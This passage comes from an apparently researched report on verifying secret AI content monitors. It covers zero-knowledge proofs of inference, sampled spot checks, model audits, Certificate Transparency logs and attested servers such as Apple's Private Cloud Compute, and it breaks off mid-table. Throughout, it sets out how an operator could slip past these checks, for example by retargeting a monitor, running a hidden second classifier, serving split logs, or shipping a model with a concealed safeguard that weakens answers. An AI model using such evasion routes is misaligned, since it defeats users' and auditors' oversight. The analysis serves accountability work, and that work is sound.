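noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* mentions a 2025 preprint that gives a proving time of 150 seconds per token for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on one processor core, but does not describe how the figure was measured. At that rate, a 1,000-token message would take about 42 hours. Solberg's prover handled 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds with a model four times as large. A 1,000-token message would take less than that, or about 23 seconds if the time fell in proportion. Much of the gain comes from using a powerful graphics card instead of one processor core.

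Generating a proof takes far more computation than the work it proves. Solberg puts the proving time at 41 to 50 times the running time of the integer model, and the cost at 6.4 US cents for a 4,096-token request. In *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that FlashProve's overhead is 70 to 95 times. At FlashProve's speed, proving the verdicts on a million messages a day would require about 107 H100s running continuously, and a billion messages a day would require over 100,000. Safety classifiers can be much smaller than Llama 4 Maverick, which would reduce the cost, but proving the verdict on every message still looks unaffordable for a large service.

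None of the four vendors in Ansari's September 2026 comparison offered zkML. FlashProve came out that November as open-source prototype code, not as a feature of Claude. Its results make Ansari's estimate that the cost was orders of magnitude too high harder to maintain, at least for occasional proofs.

### Spot checks

An operator can produce proofs with much less computation by proving only a sample of the calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the operator records every intermediate value of a run and publishes a root hash of the record. The checker picks a few random paths from the output back to the input. The operator reveals the values along those paths, and the checker tests whether each one follows from the ones before it.

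On Llama-2-7B, Anchuri and colleagues needed 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the record and about 12 milliseconds to check the sample. zkLLM, the full cryptographic proof they used for comparison, took 388 seconds to produce and 2.4 seconds to check. The sampled proof is larger, at about 1.7 MB compared with 183 kB for zkLLM. Its size roughly doubles when the checker holds only a commitment to the weights, because the operator must then reveal the relevant weights too.

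Because a sample can miss a false step, Anchuri and colleagues recommend the method for audits, services that answer many queries, and companies that would face a penalty if caught. If each check had a one in ten chance of exposing a substituted model, 44 checks would have a 99% chance of exposing it.

The security argument also assumes that models that behave differently have clearly different intermediate values. The assumption held in experiments on Llama-2-7B and an image classifier, and several methods of faking a record failed. The assumption is less reassuring for a retargeted monitor, which might differ from the declared one only on a few pictures or one subject.

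Song's FlashProve-Next has a similar limit. The company runs its usual floating-point model, and a separate program later proves randomly chosen parts of the calculation. At the default settings, a company could get just under half the computation wrong, measured by the work involved, and still pass every time. Reducing the tolerated share to a tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073, and proving then takes about 6.6 times as much work.

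Song chose the defaults to catch companies that save money by running a smaller or more heavily compressed model, which affects most of the calculation. Retargeting a monitor may not necessarily save money, and changing a threshold affects almost none of the calculation. For a monitor, it would make sense to prove the final steps in full and use sampling only for the rest.

### Audits of a secret model

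Each proof of inference covers one input. Two papers from 2024 show how outsiders could also check how the committed model behaves in general.

In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) consider a copyright holder who suspects that a company trained a model on her work. The company will not show her its data, and the two may be unable to agree on an auditor. Under the paper's protocol, ZKAudit, the company publishes commitments to the training data and the weights, with a proof that training on that data produced those weights. An outsider can then ask a question about the data or the model, and the company returns the answer with a proof that it is correct. The protocol reveals the model's architecture but keeps the weights and data secret.

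An outsider could ask how many of a monitor's training examples labelled as targets match a given news photograph. This would examine the examples that shaped the classifier's answers, whereas earlier checks could examine only the answers. But the company chooses the labels it commits to, so a proof of training cannot show that a picture labelled as abuse really is abuse. Someone with permission to see the pictures would still have to look. The proof also would not rule out a backdoor that the company planted through its choice of random numbers.

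*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes how a company can prove its model's test scores without revealing the weights. Companies publish accuracy or bias scores that outsiders cannot reproduce because the weights are private. In the paper's system, the company runs the model on a public test set and produces a proof for each answer. Each proof contains the same hash of the weights. Anyone can check the proofs, compare the answers with the correct ones and compute the score.

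The company can publish every answer or only the total. Publishing every answer lets outsiders look for problems the company did not test for. South and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition system that has good overall accuracy but works much better for white men than for other people. Publishing only the total keeps competitors from training on the answers, but the company must also prove that it added them up correctly. In either case, the general design of the model becomes public. The paper demonstrates the method on small models, including image classifiers and language models.

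An operator could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its committed classifier flagged only three of 10,000 lawful political posts. Users would also need assurance that the same classifier was judging their messages. South and colleagues suggest that a company answer immediately and produce the proof later ("predict, then prove"), or produce it only when a customer challenges an answer.

Requiring proofs only for challenged decisions would keep the computation manageable. If an operator used a different classifier for 1% of its decisions, 300 randomly chosen challenges would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But if it used the other classifier only on the messages of a few journalists, challenges from everyone else would find nothing. A secret match would look like a pass to the journalists, so they could challenge it only if the operator had to prove passes as well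 as flags.

### Fresh test data

A proved test score applies only to the data used in the test. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) found in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a certificate earned on test data the company already knew may not predict how the model behaves in use.

Luck and colleagues' remedy is to test the model on data that is independent of both the model and its training data. The company first commits to the finished model. The auditor then draws the test examples, and the company proves how the committed model performed on them. They prove that a model that passes also has the certified property on other data from the same source, within a small margin of error that the auditor can calculate. Once the company has seen much of the test data, the auditor needs new examples for the next certificate. Three of the nine published schemes that Luck and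 colleagues reviewed already met this standard.

A civil society group testing a monitor in this way could not rely on a standard collection of famous protest photographs, because the operator would know the collection. Lawful photographs taken after the commitment would be better. If the auditor drew 10,000 of them at random and the classifier flagged none, she could be 95% confident that it flags fewer than about three in 10,000 photographs from that source.

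The test would still be weak evidence about rare targets. If one picture in a million showed a particular leaflet, the auditor's 10,000 pictures would have only a 1% chance of including it.

### What a valid proof leaves open

If an operator could prove every verdict, users would know that a fixed model had judged their content, and they could compare commitments to confirm that the same model had judged everyone's. The proofs would not show them everything the model responded to. Jain's scanner, which has the hidden second purpose of recognising a particular person, would yield valid proofs for every picture, including pictures of that person.

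The commitment has to cover more than the weights. Some monitors are language models that follow written instructions, and an operator can retarget one by adding a sentence to its instructions. Song's scheme commits to hidden prompts as well as weights for this reason. The commitment must also include the threshold and any fixed changes to the user's text, or the operator could alter them without affecting the proof.

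Such a commitment would probably not have exposed Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard. Anthropic had included the safeguard from the first day, so it could have been part of the committed program, and the proofs for weakened answers would still have been valid. A commitment would have been more useful if Anthropic had added the safeguard later, because the published code would have changed.

A second monitor could run alongside the one covered by the proof. Song explains that a proof shows only that the company holds a record of a correct calculation, not which machine did what. Under Song's scheme, a company saves nothing by answering with a cheaper model and calculating the correct record afterwards, because that costs at least as much as doing the work honestly. But an operator whose aim is surveillance may accept the extra cost. It could run the declared classifier, give the user a valid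 proof that her message passed, and send a copy to another classifier that looks for something else. Song's first version leaves out content produced by separate models, such as external classifiers, and each of them would need its own commitment. An outsider can demand proofs only for the models she knows about, so ruling out others would require something like attested hardware.

The input may not be genuine either. A user who checks a verdict on her own message can see that the proof refers to the right text. A regulator checking an annual error rate usually cannot see users' messages, so the operator would provide commitments to them instead. She could confirm that the classifier flagged 300 of a million hidden inputs, but the operator might have invented the inputs. The later correction to Kroll's protocol, which has the person affected make a commitment too, suggests a partial solution.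 If users' devices committed to each message before sending it, the operator could not replace the messages, though it might leave some out of the total.

The proof does not cover anything that happens after the verdict, so the operator can prove that the classifier returned "pass" and still report the user.

Solberg notes that software for checking mathematical proofs has verified the security of FlashProve's protocol, but that Anthropic has only tested the programs that implement it. An error in the program that checks FlashProve's proofs could cause it to accept a false one.

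Operators may have to replace a commitment even when they have not retrained the classifier. In FlashProve, hiding the weights limits each commitment to 688,127 batches. With 24 messages in a batch, a service that proved a million verdicts a day would need a new commitment after about 16 days. Users could not tell this routine replacement from a switch to a retargeted model unless the operator also proved that the old and new commitments contained the same weights. They would also need a reliable record of when the operator published each commitment.

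## Certificate Transparency and what public logs catch

Since 2013, Certificate Transparency has kept a reliable public record of the certificates that identify websites to browsers. It has been in use longer than any other transparency log. It helped expose years of bad practice at one of the largest certificate companies, but its history also shows that a bad entry can be public for a year and a half before the people it affects notice.

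### The DigiNotar breach

When a browser connects to google.com, the server presents a certificate, which is a signed statement that a particular encryption key belongs to that domain. The signature comes from a certificate authority. Browsers trust hundreds of these authorities, and any of them can issue a certificate for any site.

*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) is a report for the Dutch government on an intrusion at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. An intruder entered the company's network in June 2011 and issued the first rogue certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed the breach on 19 July and revoked the rogue certificates it knew about. By the end of the month it believed it had contained the problem, but it had missed a certificate for google.com. For weeks, attackers used that certificate to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 people, almost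 all of them in Iran. The certificate became public only on 28 August, when someone posted its contents online.

The investigators identified 531 rogue certificates but could not rule out more, because DigiNotar had kept its logs on the servers that the intruder controlled, and they found signs of tampering. Google had no routine way to learn that a Dutch company had issued a certificate in its name. Outsiders are in much the same position when an operator keeps the only record of changes to its monitor.

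### Inclusion and consistency proofs

Certificate Transparency gives certificate authorities a strong reason to publish what they issue. Before issuing a certificate, the authority normally sends a draft to several public logs. Each log returns a signed receipt that commits it to adding the entry, usually within 24 hours. The authority puts the receipts into the finished certificate, and the major browsers reject certificates that lack receipts from enough approved logs. Anyone can download the entries, and log-watching services alert website owners when a certificate for their domain appears.

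The log arranges its entries in a hash tree and regularly signs the root hash. The toy rule used earlier for a target list also works here. It adds three times the first number to seven times the second and keeps the last three digits. The first four entries below are the same as before, and the log has since added four more.

| Level | Values |
|---|---|
| Entries | 412, 087, 930, 256, 145, 703, 368, 521 |
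| Pairs | 845, 582, 356, 751 |
| Groups of four | 609, 325 |
| Root | 102 |

Suppose a website's certificate is the seventh entry, 368. To prove that this entry is included, the log supplies the numbers 521, 356 and 609. The checker combines 368 with 521 to get 751, then 356 with 751 to get 325, and finally 609 with 325 to get 102. This matches the signed root, so the entry is in the log. The proof needs one number for each level of the tree, so doubling the size of the log adds one number, and a log with 65 million entries needs at most 26.

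Real logs use slightly different calculations for entries and for the values above them, because otherwise someone might pass off an intermediate value such as 751 as an entry. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), a revised version of the standard, specifies both calculations.

A consistency proof shows that the log has only added entries. Suppose a checker saved the root, 609, when the log had four entries. The log now supplies 325, which covers the four new entries. Combining 609 with 325 gives the current root, 102, so the first four entries are unchanged and in the same order. If the log had replaced 930 with 518, the new root would be 146. With a real hash function, the log could not feasibly find a number that combines with 609 to give 146. The proof takes a few more numbers when the old log does not fill a complete branch of the tree, but it stays short.

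### Exposing a split view

A dishonest log operator can pass both tests by keeping two trees, showing the victims' browsers one that contains the rogue certificate and the website's owner one that does not. Suppose the owner's version has 902 as its seventh entry instead of 368, which makes its root 600. Every proof she checks against 600 will pass. But if she compares roots with someone who has 102 for the same eight-entry log, they will have two contradictory statements signed by the log, which its operator cannot easily deny.

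Getting users to compare what a log has shown them is difficult. *Gossiping in CT* (Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter, 2018) described three ways to share what different users had seen, but the draft standard expired. Log-watching services collect signed roots and check them against the entries they download. Browsers contribute little. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz and Künnemann, 2026) found no browser that checks inclusion proofs itself. Browsers rely instead on the log's signed promise to include the certificate. Checking proofs would take extra work, and requesting one from a log would reveal which site the user was visiting.

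Chrome checks some of those promises afterwards. In the design described in Google's *Opt-in SCT Auditing*, users who have agreed to share security data send Google a sample of the receipts they encounter, and Google checks that the logs really added the entries. Treitz and Künnemann used automated proof software to test whether such designs always identify everyone responsible for a false certificate and never blame anyone innocent. Basic Certificate Transparency meets this standard only if the log is honest. In their model, auditing like Chrome's removes the need for an honest log, but gossip does not. In practice, Chrome's auditing covers only a sample, and *Opt-in SCT Auditing* acknowledges that an attacker could still misuse a certificate undetected.

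Under Merkle Tree Certificates, a proposed redesign described in a presentation on transparency.dev, browsers would do the checking. Each certificate contains an inclusion proof and signatures from witnesses, which are independent parties that sign a root only after confirming that it extends the last one they signed. To show a split view, a log would need the cooperation of enough witnesses to satisfy the browser. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, is testing the design with Chrome. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) explains that the main motive is efficiency, because quantum-resistant signatures are large.

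Witnesses would also suit a log of target lists, since there are few updates to sign. As an alternative, *Fortress* (2026) explores using the social connections among a service's own users to detect inconsistent versions.

### The Symantec certificates

On 14 September 2015, Thawte, a brand of the security company Symantec, issued a draft certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Google found it in the public logs (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015, *Improved Digital Certificate Security*). The certificate came from an internal Symantec test and was valid for one day, and Google had no reason to think it had put users at risk.

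After an investigation, Symantec reported that it had issued 23 test certificates without the domain owners' knowledge. Google then found several more using only the logs and "a few minutes of work" (Sleevi, 2015, *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*). Symantec looked again and found another 164, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. Google responded by requiring Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016.

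In January 2017 the independent researcher Andrew Ayer published an analysis of the logs, identifying about 270 suspicious certificates that contained the words "test" or "example". Symantec's statement *Issue T* traced 127 of them to CrossCert, a Korean partner that could issue certificates under Symantec's authority.

The investigation then moved beyond the logs. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* records that Symantec had relied on audits to supervise its partners but had not noticed that CrossCert's audit left out some of the systems CrossCert could use. CrossCert had narrowed the audit to save money. The Hacker News (2017) reported that Symantec called Google's figure of 30,000 misissued certificates "exaggerated and misleading". That figure is close to the total number of certificates Symantec's partners had issued, which Symantec had promised to recheck if necessary. Mozilla lists only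 the 127 as confirmed.

Browser makers agreed to phase out their trust in Symantec's certificates. Under *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (Google, 2017), Chrome would stop accepting nearly all of them in October 2018. Symantec announced that it would sell its certificate business to another authority, DigiCert.

The logs had exposed problems that Symantec's own reviews had missed twice. But these were careless tests, some containing the word "test", and a capable attacker would leave fewer clues. The penalty also depended on the browser makers, who could make a company's certificates worthless with a software update. Nobody outside a photo service or an AI company has that kind of power over its monitor, although regulators can impose penalties.

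### Twelve certificates that Cloudflare missed

Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for the IP address 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. Cloudflare uses that address for a service that looks up website addresses for millions of devices. Fina said it had entered the address by mistake during internal tests. All twelve certificates appeared in public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, from people outside the company.

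Few companies were better placed than Cloudflare to notice the unauthorized certificates, since it runs its own logs and sells a service that watches for unexpected certificates. Cloudflare admitted three failures in *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). Its system did not send alerts about certificates for IP addresses. It had too many legitimate certificates to review by hand and had not built good enough filters. Because the alerts were so noisy, it had not turned them on for all its domains. Its staff also mishandled the first two outside reports of the problem.

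Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates, and considered itself lucky that Fina had logged them. Microsoft's software trusted Fina, but Chrome, Firefox and Apple's software did not, so their logging rules gave Fina no reason to log the certificates. Chrome has since tightened its policy, and DigiCert tells customers they can no longer opt out of logging. However, Chrome's policy binds only the authorities that Chrome trusts.

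Even a diligent owner may miss relevant entries. The survey *SoK: Log Based Transparency Enhancing Technologies* (2023) notes that log watchers cannot guarantee they have retrieved a complete set of certificates, so a fraudulent one can be in the log unnoticed.

### Broken logs and running costs

Logs also fail. Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of which ended the log. In six, the log had issued receipts for certificates that it never added. In four, it had signed contradictory roots, as it would in a split view. Ayer traces all four to mistakes, such as using a real log's key for a test log. Contradictory roots therefore prove that something is wrong with a log, but not that anyone intended it. An operator caught sending two versions of a target list could also claim that it was a mistake.

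The checks can detect a single flipped bit. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) describes how Ayer's software raised an alert because the first 65,569,149 entries in a log called Yeti 2022 did not produce the root that the log had signed. One bit had flipped in the hash of one entry, perhaps because of a hardware fault or a cosmic ray. The log could not withdraw the signed root or find an entry to match it, so browsers had to stop relying on the log. Websites kept working because their certificates also carried receipts from other logs.

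Chrome's auditing also caught a failure in March 2025, when it found that two DigiCert logs had issued receipts for many certificates they had not yet added. Chrome retired both logs, as DeBlasio (2025) announced in *Retiring DigiCert Wyvern2025h1 and Sphinx2025h1 in Chrome*.

Running a log used to be expensive. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues most of the world's publicly trusted certificates, was paying nearly a million dollars a year for its original logs, according to *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025). Each database covered six months or a year of certificates and held 7 to 10 terabytes. A newer design stores the log as plain files, and *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (McPherrin, 2025) cites an estimate of about $10,000 a year for one such log. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* lists only logs of the new type.

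A log of target-list versions would be tiny by comparison, because an operator that updated its list daily would add only 365 root hashes a year.

### Who could recognise a bad entry

A certificate log deters misconduct only if its readers include someone who can recognize a false certificate and has a reason to look for one. The owner of the domain named on a certificate meets both conditions, because she knows which certificates she requested and is among the people a false one would harm.

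People affected by a monitor's target list can't recognize their own material in a log of root hashes or model fingerprints. If an operator added a political leaflet to the list, the leaflet's author would find nothing in the log that referred to her. People could use the log to check when the list changed and whether everyone had the same one, but not whether it matched the declared policy.

If an outside certifier signed each version, as in the Princeton design, readers could at least notice a version that no certifier had approved.

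An unreadable log is still useful as evidence. If an employee leaks a retargeted list, outsiders can compute its root and look for it in the log. A match would show that the list is genuine and when the operator published its root. The risk of a leak gives the operator some reason not to retarget the list, provided that it has to log the list it uses. Browsers enforce logging for certificates by rejecting those without receipts. A phone could similarly refuse an unlogged target list, but when the monitor runs on the operator's own server, no user's device can refuse the list.

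### Logs of software, keys and models

Developers have adapted the same idea to other kinds of data.

| Log | What it records | Who checks it | Claims it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go checksum database | A hash of each version of a software package | Developers' tools, when they download a package | 1 and 2, for the package |
| Google's Pixel binary log | A digest of each official system image | Phone owners and researchers | 1 and 2, for the system image |
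| WhatsApp's key log | The public encryption keys of each account | Users' apps, with Cloudflare as outside auditor | 2 and 5, for the keys |
| Sigstore | Signatures on software and AI models | People who download the files, and signers watching for misuse of their names | 1 and 2, for the signed files |

The Pixel log is the most relevant to client-side scanning, because a scanner could be part of the phone's system software. An owner can read her phone's digest and check that it is in the log. If Google built a special version for one journalist, it would have to either log the digest, where others could notice it, or leave it out, in which case the journalist's check would fail. But the digest does not show what the software does, and it does not cover a target list that the phone downloads later. A compromised phone might also report a false digest, and Apple's displayed root hash had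 the same weakness.

WhatsApp could read someone's encrypted messages by giving her contacts a false key, but her own phone can identify a false entry in WhatsApp's key log. Cloudflare checks that each new version of the log properly extends the last, without judging whether any key is genuine. These checks protect against interception, but they would not reveal a scanner that read messages on the phone before encryption, because it would leave every key unchanged.

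Sigstore is a free signing service for open-source software, and its model-signing tool extends the method to AI models. The tool hashes every file in a model and signs the list of hashes, and the public log records the signature. Anyone who downloads the model can hash the files again to confirm that they match the ones the developer signed. Developers can also search the log for signatures made in their names without their knowledge, much as website owners look for certificates they didn't request. But a customer who sends prompts to a company's server never receives the model's files, so she can't check them against the log.

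## Apple's Private Cloud Compute and attested servers

Customers cannot hash the files on a company's server, but hardware inside the server can do it for them. In June 2024 Apple announced Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. An iPhone checks which software the server is running before it sends a request. The same method could show users which monitor a server runs, although Apple did not build PCC as a monitor.

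Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains why encryption alone does not keep users' requests private. A server has to read a request to answer it, so the operator of an ordinary AI service can read it too. If a new version of the service started recording requests, outside researchers could not tell.

### From the chip to the phone

The check begins with a secret key in the server's hardware. According to Apple's platform security guide (Apple, 2026), each chip generates a random key during manufacture and fuses it into its own circuits. This happens entirely inside the Secure Enclave, a separate protected processor, so neither Apple nor its suppliers can see or store the key. Apple issues each PCC server a certificate for keys based on this one, and phones refuse to send data to a server without a valid certificate.

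The server also measures its software as it starts up. The first code to run is built permanently into the chip. It hashes the next piece of software before running it, and each piece does the same for the next. The results go into a running hash. The toy rule used earlier for target lists (three times the first number plus seven times the second, keeping only the last three digits) illustrates this.

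| Software, in order of loading | Hash | Running hash | Running hash with an altered AI program (518) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up program | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Operating system | 087 | 845 | 845 |
| AI program | 930 | 045 | 161 |
| Model | 256 | 927 | 275 |

The operating system adds an altered AI program's hash, 518, before the program starts, so the program cannot hide the change. With a real hash function, nothing loaded later could feasibly restore 927.

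The server then signs an attestation containing the final value and a public key for encrypting requests. The phone looks for 927 in a public log of PCC releases, which outsiders can check much as they can a certificate log. If the value is there, the phone encrypts the request so that only servers it has checked can read it. If the server reports 275, the phone sends nothing.

A PCC server can run only code that Apple has signed and approved for that particular machine, and it cannot load more code after start-up.

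### Which claims the chain supports

Attestation and the log are good evidence that the software does not change until the next visible release. They also tie the current release to the server that handles the request, which a log alone cannot do.

Even with attestation and a public log, an operator could give some users different software by logging two releases and sending a journalist's requests to servers running the second. Apple tries to prevent this by making it hard to tell who sent each request. Each request passes through a relay run by another company, which hides the user's internet address, and carries a single-use credential that shows the sender may use the service without identifying her. The equipment that assigns requests to servers therefore cannot pick out the journalist's. To reach her, Apple would have to run the second release on many servers and process many other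 people's requests with it.

The attestation covers all the code on the server, so it supports the claim that nothing else runs better than any list, proof or log does. Shiina and colleagues' objection still applies, since even attested code can send data elsewhere. Apple responded by leaving out remote login and general-purpose logging, and only records of a kind specified in advance can leave the machine. A researcher who reads the code can therefore look for a second monitor or an undeclared recipient.

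### What researchers can examine

Apple promised to publish the software image of every PCC release. In *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, Apple announced in October 2024 that anyone with a recent Mac with 16 gigabytes of memory could download the releases, run one in a simulated server, send it requests and modify its software. The tools for doing this also check the log's consistency. Apple offered up to $1 million for a way to run arbitrary code on PCC remotely, and up to $100,000 for a way to run code that the attestation does not cover.

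Apple released source code for some important components under a limited licence, including the code that creates and checks attestations, the program that enforces the check on the user's device, and the filter for outgoing logs. For most of the rest, researchers have only compiled programs, which take much longer to understand. The simulated server runs demonstration models. Apple's description of what it publishes covers the operating system, applications and other executable programs but does not mention the weights of the production models. A monitor's weights might determine most of what it looks for.

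Apple may publish an image up to 90 days after adding the release to the log, so a phone can trust software that no outsider has examined. A retargeted release would leave lasting evidence, but it could run for weeks before outsiders could examine it.

*PCC* (2024), which the security company Trail of Bits wrote soon after Apple's announcement, noted the cryptographer Matthew Green's concern that it was unclear which machine-learning code Apple would release. Trail of Bits had demonstrated an attack that swaps a model's weights as the model loads. An outsider therefore needs to know that no other code can change the model between measurement and use, which is one reason Apple's ban on unapproved code matters.

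In July 2026 a researcher reported a serious flaw that he had found using Apple's tools. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes the flaw, which was in the software that prepares a PCC server during start-up. It let attackers write files with full system privileges and send operational data about AI requests to their own server. Amir (2026), in *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability*, reported that Apple paid Drinor Selmanaj, the security company's founder, $150,000. That was the most Apple had offered for reaching users' request data from a privileged position on the network.

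The discovery counts in favour of Apple's openness, since outsiders could not have studied a conventional AI service's start-up software this way. It also shows how much depends on people reading the code, since part of the weakness was visible in source that Apple had published. An attestation identifies the release a server is running but doesn't show whether that release has flaws, so a phone would accept a server running a flawed release until Apple withdrew it.

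### Private Cloud Compute leaves Apple's data centres

For its first two years, PCC ran only on Apple's chips. In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that some requests would run in Google's data centres, on servers with NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs), Intel processors and a Google security chip called Titan. The models also draw on the technology behind Google's Gemini.

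Apple still decides which software its phones will trust, but another company now has physical control of some of the machines. Apple keeps an append-only register of all the Google hardware in PCC. For components that could leak user data if compromised, the attestation must rely on hardware from at least two independent manufacturers, so a dishonest chip maker could not defeat the check alone.

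The new servers lacked some protections at first, and Apple said it would add them gradually during a summer preview. It promised to publish all the software, give researchers access to live servers in a research mode, and update its security guide later in the year.

PCC has also gained functions, according to a newer contents list for Apple's guide captured by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' documents. PCC can now run agents that use tools over several exchanges, generate images, and write descriptions of home security camera recordings. One server may pass work to another after checking the second server's attestation on the phone's behalf.

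The guide also describes settings and data files that Apple can distribute to servers to manage their behaviour between restarts. If a monitor's server fetched its target list or threshold this way after start-up, an attestation of the programs alone would stay valid even if the list or threshold changed. An auditor would have to establish which files the attestation covers and what the others can do. She could start with Apple's documentation of the programs that accept such settings.

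### WhatsApp's and Google's versions

Meta and Google have built similar services. WhatsApp's Private Processing lets a language model summarise a user's unread messages, and Meta says the company gets no access to them. Google's Private AI Compute handles requests from phones such as the Pixel. Both companies paid NCC Group, a security consultancy, to review their designs.

| | Apple | WhatsApp | Google |
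|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Apple chips, and since 2026 Intel, NVIDIA and Google chips | AMD processors, NVIDIA GPUs | AMD processors, Google's own AI chips |
| Who checks the attestation of the first server | The phone | The app | A central Google service |
| Who keeps the log of software | Apple | Cloudflare | Google |

Both services also contain monitors of a sort. WhatsApp runs a second model that checks whether each summary meets Meta's standards. Google runs safety modules that check answers against its policies and look for copyrighted material. An operator that wanted to offer users an attested safety classifier could therefore follow an existing arrangement.

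#### WhatsApp

*Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli et al., 2025) reports the results of NCC Group's 115 working days reviewing WhatsApp's service. Cloudflare's log for the service records hashes of both the software and the instructions given to the language models, so Meta could not reword the checking model's instructions to make it look for something else without changing a logged hash.

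The reviewers made 21 findings, and three of the most serious correspond closely to the claims an outsider would want to check:

| Problem | Claim at risk |
|---|---|
| The protected machine accepted extra network connections, through which private data could have left | 4. Nothing else runs |
| Meta itself supplied an encryption setting and could have given chosen users a malicious one | 2. Everyone gets the same |
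| An old version with known flaws could have passed the log check indefinitely | 5. All this stays true |

Meta addressed all three. By the end of the review it had fixed 16 of the 21 problems, accepted the risk of four, and left one low-risk problem open because it planned further development.

A second review, Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), found different faults. It lists 28 issues, eight of them serious. One was that the attestations were not guaranteed to be recent. Without proof that an attestation is recent, a valid signature does not show that a server is running the named software now. CyberInsider (2026) reported that Meta dealt with the problems before launch, but that the findings were not public until April 2026.

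These reviews helped users, because several of the faults would have undermined the system's guarantees. They are less useful as evidence about the service today, because Bakos Lang and colleagues examined a snapshot of code that was still changing, and they warn that the version at launch might differ. If a reviewer published the hash of the version she examined, users could look for it in Cloudflare's log to see whether their messages were going to that version or a later one.

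The reviewers also note that users must still trust Meta not to hide malicious behaviour in the parts that are not open source, to guard its software signing keys, and not to conspire with Cloudflare or with Fastly, the company that relays the requests. To remove the first requirement, they recommend making all the code public and letting others compile it to confirm that they get the same programs.

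#### Google

NCC Group's consultants spent 100 working days on Google's service. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025) describes a system in which a central controller called Borg Prime, rather than the phone, checks attestations. The phone encrypts data with a key built into its software, and Google's key store decrypts that data only for servers that Borg Prime has approved.

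This arrangement protects users against a dishonest employee, who would have to get past controls that no single person can override, but not against the company itself. The reviewers conclude that Google has limited the risk of exposure well "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". Google could have Borg Prime approve a server that sent copies of users' data elsewhere without the phone detecting it.

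Anderson and colleagues consider this unavoidable. Some chip has to read the data to process it, and whoever designs that chip could build in a way to extract the data. In principle, a company could compute on data that stays encrypted, but the known methods are many orders of magnitude too slow for AI.

The argument about the chips is correct and applies equally to Apple. But a phone still benefits from checking attestations itself, because Google would then have to tamper with hardware or publish the altered software's hash. Either is riskier for Google than having a central service approve the wrong machine. At the time of the review, Google published hashes of the software in a ledger and planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence and more of the programs.

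The reviewers' most notable findings were rated low risk. One was that the timing of messages through the relay that hides users' internet addresses might reveal who sent a request. Google replied that the number of people using the service made this difficult in practice. The review did not cover the AMD-based platform underneath, so it is not evidence that the hardware protection works.

In September 2026, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* announced a new layer of the service that keeps a user's data on the servers and makes it available across devices. This makes checking the monitor more important, because a retargeted monitor could search a user's accumulated data instead of one request at a time.

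### Audits inside protected hardware

Attestation can also show how someone tested a model. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues at the University of Cambridge consider a company that will not release its model's weights and an auditor who will not release her test questions. They put the weights and the questions into a protected area running test code that both have agreed on, so neither has to trust the other. The code runs the test and releases the score with an attestation that identifies the code, the model and the test set. A user can later check that the server answering her has attested to the same model. The researchers built a prototype and ran standard safety tests on Meta's Llama 3.1.

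This would suit a secret monitor well. A civil society group could test the monitor with protest photographs without the operator learning which pictures worried the group. Unlike the public test sets in South and colleagues' zero-knowledge evaluations, these pictures could be reused to test the next version, as long as the code releases only the score.

The auditor must be sure that the agreed code does not leak her questions, and the company that it does not leak the weights. Each can read the code beforehand to check. Both must also trust the hardware manufacturer, whereas a zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematical assumptions instead.

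In return for that trust, they get a method that is fast enough for everyday use. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) found that turning on the protection in NVIDIA's H100 slowed most typical language model requests by less than 7%, and had almost no effect with larger models and longer texts. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) found that the same type of GPU lost 4% to 8% of its throughput. The GPU does its calculations at normal speed, and most of the delay comes from moving encrypted data between it and the main processor. By comparison, recent zero-knowledge provers for large models need roughly 40 to 95 times as much computation as the model itself.

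These figures are for the H100 generation. NVIDIA has announced that PCC on Google Cloud uses its newer Blackwell GPUs, which it advertises as running almost as fast with the protection on as with it off.

### The operator has the machines

Attestation first appealed to companies that rent servers and want protection from the provider's staff and from hackers. A user who wants to check a monitor has a harder problem, because the operator she distrusts usually owns the server, employs the people who can open it, and can spend as long as it likes tampering with the hardware.

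Three research projects in the autumn of 2025 showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat the protection cheaply by attaching equipment to the server's memory. Researchers at KU Leuven, Birmingham and Durham carried out Battering RAM, and teams led from Georgia Tech and Purdue carried out WireTap and TEE.fail.

| Project | Protection defeated | Cost of equipment | Effect on attestation |
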